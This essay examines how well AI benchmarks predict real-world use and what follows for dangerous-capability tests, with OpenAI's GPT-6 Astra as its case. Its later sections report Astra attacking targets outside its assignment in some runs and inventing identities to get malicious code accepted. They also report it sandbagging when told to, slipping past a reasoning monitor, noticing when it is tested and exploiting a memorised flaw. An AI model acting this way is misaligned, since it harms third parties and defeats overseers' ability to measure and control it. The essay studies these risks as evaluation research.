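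Language models show a similar pattern, though the evidence is thinner. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) tested whether 23 models' scores on four common-sense benchmarks predicted their results on eight common-sense tasks. With model size and results on unrelated tests accounted for, the scores consistently helped to predict results on two tasks, tracking people's false beliefs and judging whether a sequence of physical events was plausible. They were poor predictors of which models would recognise sarcasm. Some tasks had fewer than 100 questions, so the weak predictions may be partly due to chance.

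*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest in which 149 teams built AI agents to help maintain industrial equipment. Teams could see their scores on a public test, and the organisers also scored entries on a hidden one. For planning, the rank correlation between the two tests was 0.69 among 20 teams, where 1 means the same order and 0 means unrelated orders. Those teams scored an average of 11.3 points lower on the hidden test. For carrying out the plans, the correlation was −0.13, but with only 13 teams the true figure could be anywhere from −0.64 to 0.45. The paper also cites the ImageNet study as showing that rankings are not preserved, which is the reverse of what that study found.

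None of these studies measured timing, so the evidence on it comes from the famous cases, where forecasts have been both too early and too late. Machine translation took about forty years instead of the five Dostert predicted, and robotaxis came later than nearly everyone in the business had promised, while AI hacking improved faster than the UK's AI Security Institute had projected. A score measures a system's performance on one day. Forecasting a date also requires knowing how fast the system will improve, how good it has to be, and what else has to happen before people are allowed to use it.

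### How most benchmarks measure up

Few benchmarks have the features that helped predict success in the famous cases. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences for new language-model benchmarks. They used keywords and a language model to narrow these to 522 papers, which 29 experts read, keeping 445. The experts answered a fixed list of questions about what each benchmark was meant to measure and how.

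Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 28.5% used only tasks invented for the benchmark. About 31% of the papers compared their results with a more realistic setting. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimated uncertainty, although chance can easily reorder models with similar scores. On a test of 200 questions, a model that would get 80% right in the long run can score anywhere from about 74% to 86%.

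The review covers papers up to 2024, so it misses newer benchmarks such as the Remote Labor Index, which used real projects. When two experts coded the same paper, they agreed only moderately. The exact percentages are therefore imprecise, but the 10% figure would have to be far off for the true share to be a majority.

Bean and colleagues read what benchmark makers had written. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) instead tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the scores. They grouped the benchmarks by what their makers said they measured, such as reasoning, knowledge or bias. If these labels are right, two reasoning benchmarks should rank the models more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do.

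One study dropped eight benchmarks with unusable rankings and compared how the rest ranked models. Reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as benchmarks within each group agreed with one another. Benchmarks of safety behaviour often disagreed even when they had the same label. A benchmark's scoring method predicted its rankings better than its subject did, especially when another language model did the scoring. One popular test of social bias ranked models more like a reasoning test than like other tests of bias. Its questions include which of two people is strong when the text gives no clue, and a model that reasons badly can get this wrong without being biased.

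Ability scores may agree because they all reflect some general skill, or because AI companies work on every subject at once. Epoch AI considers this an open question. In either case, a reasoning score mostly indicates that a model is good in general, which helps a buyer rank models but is much less useful for predicting how one will do at a particular job. Desai and colleagues did not compare any score with results in deployment. They point out that two good safety tests can disagree because "safety" covers many different things.

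### Technical failure and slow adoption

A long wait between a victory and routine use can mean that the system wasn't good enough, or that it was but something else delayed its use. A rough way to tell which is to ask whether the system would have worked if everyone had been willing to use it as it was.

Google's self-driving cars of 2015 were not good enough to deploy, and looser laws would mainly have produced more crashes. Watson for Oncology was not good enough either, since its choices did worse than the doctors' in Bangkok. Google's mammogram reader probably is good enough, because it still lacks only regulatory approval and the trust of some doctors. MYCIN's advice was also good enough, but using it took doctors too much time.

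Law and liability can limit the use of even a good program. In radiology, for example, a doctor is required to check each scan. Such rules also serve a purpose, and after CAD, regulators have good reason to ask makers of new programs for trials on patients.

### How far to trust the comparison

With only fifteen cases, a feature can look important by luck. If someone labelled each case yes or no by tossing a coin, the labels would match quick adoption in at least 11 of the 15 cases about 6% of the time. With six such features, the chance that at least one matches that well is about 31%, and with twenty, about 70%. Anyone who already knows how the cases turned out will also tend to think of features that fit, and to settle doubtful labels in favour of the fit. Changing CAD's "partly" on real cases to "yes" would break the neatest pattern in the table.

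None of the six questions predicts quick adoption well by itself. If "partly" counts as a no, the best one classifies 11 of the 15 cases correctly, and calling every case slow would get 10. The year alone classifies 14 correctly, because all five quick cases date from 2020 or later and Google's mammogram reader is the only slow one since then. Newer systems reach people over the internet, on computers they already own, and many can do a wider range of work. Recent slow successes are also missing from the sample, because a system from 2023 that will need fifteen years to be adopted cannot yet be a well-known success.

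*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) sorts 28 deployments, including Watson, by what went wrong. This can show how systems fail, but not what distinguishes failures from successes, because the successes may have had the same faults. For example, AlphaFold succeeded even though its test, like Watson's, left out its users.

Whether a demonstration appears to have predicted success also depends on when it is judged. In 2018, eleven years after the Urban Challenge, no driverless service was open to the public, so the race would have counted among the failures. By late 2026 Waymo was running a driverless service in 14 cities, and the same comparison would now support the opposite conclusion about the race. Google's mammogram reader could also move from the failures to the successes if regulators approve it.

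The conclusion about new cases from real use has the strongest support outside the table. Miller and colleagues' study of tissue slides and the earlier study of pneumonia X-rays both found that a high score at familiar hospitals can fall sharply at a new one, and neither study chose its cases because they were famous. No comparable study supports the conclusion about errors with minor consequences. It is plausible, and Karpathy reached a similar view from his work on self-driving cars, but for now it rests on a few case histories.

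## What the record means for tests of dangerous capabilities

AI companies now use test scores to decide whether a model is safe to release. A *dangerous-capability evaluation* tests whether a model could cause serious harm, such as an attack on a power grid, or help people cause it. High scores on exams and benchmarks have often not led to useful work, so high scores on these tests might predict harm just as poorly. That argument is somewhat convincing for biology and much less so for hacking, and it gives no reason to trust a low score.

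### How OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the company test its models for abilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI research. The framework covers severe harm, meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model rated High would make an existing danger significantly worse, and OpenAI must have safeguards ready before releasing it. A model rated Critical could create a new kind of danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards even while developing it.

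In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a goal.

OpenAI begins with automated tests. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may be dangerous. A group of company leaders reviews the results and can request slower studies by experts before it recommends a rating, so the scores alone do not determine the rating.

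In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra, and on 1 September it gave the model that rating, its first for any model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) describes studies in which Astra worked on real software while experts supervised without offering ideas. After 29 hours Astra broke into a widely used browser, but the experts then found that this copy lacked some of the public version's protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to break into the public version. It also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

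However, the security company Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The phrase "many hardened systems" is vague enough that OpenAI could have defended a lower rating, but it chose the more cautious one. Astra later succeeded against the Zero Energy network in every completed run, which makes it less likely that the higher rating was a mistake.

In biology OpenAI rated Astra High, based on four tests of how well it could solve problems in laboratory work.

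| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed three of the four thresholds if refusals count as correct. OpenAI calls the rating precautionary and says trials in real laboratories may change it.

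### False alarms and false assurances

A dangerous-capability evaluation gives a *false alarm* when it wrongly indicates that a model could do serious harm in practice, and a *false assurance* when it wrongly indicates that a model could not.

False alarms do harm because the precautions they trigger can delay and restrict useful models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company delayed parts of the model's development and release. The company also limited advanced security work to a small group of testers at first, so most defenders had to wait for a tool that might have found flaws in their systems. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the safeguards can also interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

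A false assurance could cost far more than a false alarm. Suppose precautions cost $1 billion and the harm they might prevent would cost $200 billion. The precautions are worth taking if they reduce the chance of that harm by more than half a percentage point. A sensible company would therefore accept many false alarms to avoid one false assurance.

The calculation is limited because nobody knows these probabilities well. One company's precautions also achieve less if others soon offer the same abilities without similar precautions. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that restrictions gain a few months at most, because freely downloadable models are close behind the best ones.

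False alarms are also hard to learn from. Doctors could see that Watson had failed when it gave poor advice. But when a company restricts a model and no disaster follows, outsiders can't tell whether the safeguards worked or the model posed little danger.

### The argument that tests overstate danger

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that new AI abilities change the world slowly. Researchers develop a method, companies build products from it, and people and organisations then adopt the products and rearrange their work around them. Each stage takes time. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until their owners redesigned them around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5%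 to 3.5% of work hours.

They also argue that tests are a poor guide to performance in use. The software company Epic's program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. This revealed the diagnosis in old records, but a program meant to warn doctors early could not rely on it.

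This reasoning would lead us to expect dangerous-capability evaluations to overstate the risk in practice. Virology questions are easy to score, but producing a virus takes materials, equipment and practical skill. The 2025 laboratory trial supports that expectation, because beginners with access to models that had outscored virologists on a written test completed the work no more often than beginners without them.

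Narayanan and Kapoor do not take the argument that far themselves. In their 2026 essay, they explain that they expect gradual effects on jobs because adoption is slow. Their view of misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability, since an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes even the economic part of the argument, that advanced AI will be slow to spread. The quick adoption of several systems since 2020 gives that objection some support.

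### Why an attacker can use an unreliable tool

A hospital that buys a diagnostic program needs it to work for nearly every patient, and must also connect it to its records, train staff and answer for mistakes. A criminal with a hacking program can skip approvals, disregard liability and ignore failed attempts. Attackers "need only succeed once", according to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. A 5% success rate would be useless to the hospital, but the criminal would be almost certain to succeed at least once in 100 independent tries.

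The reply works well when attempts are cheap and roughly independent, a failure doesn't prevent the attacker from trying again, and the attacker can recognise success. Cost is the easiest of these conditions to calculate. If each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, the average cost of a success is *c*/*p*. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy cost $168, so if a system succeeded 5% of the time at that price, each break-in would cost $3,360 on average.

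Real attempts at the same task are often far from independent. On SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of tasks in one attempt. If every attempt had had the same independent chance of success, Sol would have solved about 96% (1 − 0.441^4) within four attempts, but it solved 68.7%. Some tasks were probably beyond it, so trying them again did not help. An attacker who doesn't care which company to rob can get around this by switching targets. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* accordingly expects automated attacks to be opportunistic and to exploit years of neglected security.

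Getting caught can end a series of attempts. Let *d* be the chance that a failed attempt gets the attacker caught. An attacker who keeps going until caught or successful will succeed with probability

*p*/(*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*).

If *p* is 5%, this is about 84% when *d* is 1% and about 21% when *d* is 20%. Good monitoring can therefore protect a network even when the attacker's tool stays the same.

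Finally, an attacker who can't tell success from failure doesn't know when to stop or which attempt to build on. Hacking and biology differ on this condition and on the others.

| Condition | Hacking | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap attempts | Usually, since they mostly use computing time | No, they need materials, equipment and weeks of work |
| Independent attempts | Partly, and more so across many targets | Often not, since one misunderstanding can spoil them all |
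| Survivable attempts | Often, on poorly monitored networks | Less often, since the work can be dangerous and purchases can attract attention |
| Recognisable success | Usually, since the attacker gains access | Often not, without further tests |

The reply is therefore strongest for attacks on many weakly defended computers. It is weaker for an attack on one closely watched network, and Zero Energy provided little evidence about that case because it had no human defenders.

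Slow adoption may even increase the danger from hacking, because defenders such as hospital security departments work inside organisations that are slow to change. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) says that AI can speed up most of an attacker's work, while defenders still have to coordinate their teams and install fixes without breaking anything. It predicts that AI will favour attackers in the near term, though it may favour defenders later. Kapoor and Narayanan are more hopeful, because automated tools have been better than people at finding flaws for years and, although anyone could download them, came to be used mainly for defence. But the two researchers also expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk, and the rise in exploited flaws during 2026 fits the National Academies' near-term prediction.

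In biology, OpenAI assumes that an attacker would need "repeated, tailored troubleshooting across multiple steps". If so, one dangerous answer matters less, and the company has many chances to notice the attacker and stop helping. A high score on separate written questions would then be weaker evidence of danger.

A false assurance in biology could still do harm, because the repeated attempts could come from different people. If 1,000 people each had a one-in-1,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 63%. Far fewer people would probably try, but a single success could kill a great many people, and a software update couldn't repair the damage. So even a small increase in each person's chances is worth measuring, and OpenAI's precautionary High rating is reasonable despite the disappointing laboratory trial.

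### Why a low score is weak evidence of safety

A model can score badly because the testers failed to bring out what it can do. In OpenAI's test of hands-on biological knowledge, Astra answered 38 of 60 questions correctly, below the threshold. It refused, or avoided fully answering, about 16 others. Counting those as correct raises the score from 63% to 90%, well above the threshold. The true figure is somewhere between the two, and an attacker who got around the refusals would benefit from whatever the model knew. For its hardest biology tests, OpenAI uses a version of the model without the usual refusals. Even then, it treats the results as a lower bound, because better prompts, longer runs or further training might reveal more.

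A reassuring test result can also become outdated even if the model stays the same, because tools improve. The same model can do more with better software or a second agent to check its work, as the Remote Labor Index showed. New models make the result outdated sooner. TechInformed covered a 2026 safety report under the headline *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*. By December the Zero Energy results had cast doubt on that headline, although those runs started from partial access.

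A model can also pass one test of staying within bounds and fail a slightly different one. In the test that OpenAI built after the Hugging Face break-in, Astra never attacked anything outside its assigned target. The UK's AI Security Institute then tried a different situation, in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident during a difficult hacking exercise. OpenAI's system card reports that when the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 simulated runs, or 12%. In some runs it invented identities to persuade developers to accept malicious code. When the instructions ruled out internet access, it attacked outside targets in only 2 of 500 runs.

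Public tests leave larger gaps. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions that found none about evading human oversight, self-replication or developing AI without human help. AI companies test for some of these abilities privately, so the overall gap is smaller, but outsiders have few ways to check the companies' results.

Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that at the highest setting Astra's written reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 50.6% of samples. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence of how the model would behave elsewhere. The problem is most serious for tests of what a model chooses to do, but a model could also hide its abilities by deliberately answering badly, which researchers call *sandbagging*.

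OpenAI tested this by telling Astra to do worse on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge. Its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried to hide its abilities. The experiment shows that Astra can sandbag when told to, but not whether it does so on its own.

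High scores can also mislead, for instance when a model exploits old flaws it was trained on. In one ExploitBench task, Astra couldn't exploit the flaw it was given, so it used a different one from its training. But this error leads to a false alarm, which is usually less harmful than missing a dangerous capability.

### Better tests and what they cost

The systems whose performance held up had mostly passed tests on new cases from real use, and the same approach can improve tests of dangerous capabilities. The AI Security Institute does this with simulated networks, which can take months to build. OpenAI's experts used real software, which is more realistic. The details of the setup matter too. In the browser study, the first break-in was against a version with missing protections, and a less careful team would have counted it as a success. But OpenAI hasn't named the products because their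 flaws may not be fixed yet, so outsiders can't repeat the studies.

New cases also prevent a model from succeeding by memory. OpenAI has added three biology tests based on unpublished laboratory data. Such tests need a steady supply of new data, and each still needs a sensible threshold. OpenAI found these thresholds difficult to set and relied partly on a survey of 14 experts.

Uplift trials come closest to measuring whether a model would help an attacker, and Narayanan and Kapoor regard such studies as the only sure way to measure usefulness as well. These trials are slow and need many people. In the laboratory trial, 6.6% of beginners without models completed the central tasks. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. Such a trial can't finish before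 every release, so companies will have to act on quick tests first and revise their ratings when the slower results arrive. Each new trial should use current models, because the last one tested models from mid-2025.

Repeated attempts are cheaper. If a model fails all ten attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, with 95% confidence (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05), which would be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 failures in a row. At $168 a run, that would cost about $50,000, a small sum for a company that trains such models. OpenAI already reports some scores for both one attempt and several. Ulurmak and Kurban recommend fixing the number of attempts in advance, so that testers can't choose whichever number gives the result they want.

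Forecasts are the easiest of all to make. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape*, researchers predicted in early 2025 that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from roughly 60% to 87% in about a year, and they were largely right. But they were forecasting a score, and dangerous-capability evaluations need forecasts of what happens outside the test. The researchers who ran the laboratory trial collected such forecasts beforehand, so we know that the experts were far too optimistic about the beginners.

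A company could do the same at each release by writing down how many serious attacks it expects people to carry out with the model's help over the next year, with its safeguards in place, and later publishing the actual count. The count would be incomplete because attackers hide their methods and victims often keep quiet. But if its forecasts were repeatedly too low, the company would learn that its tests were giving false assurance, possibly from small incidents before a large one.
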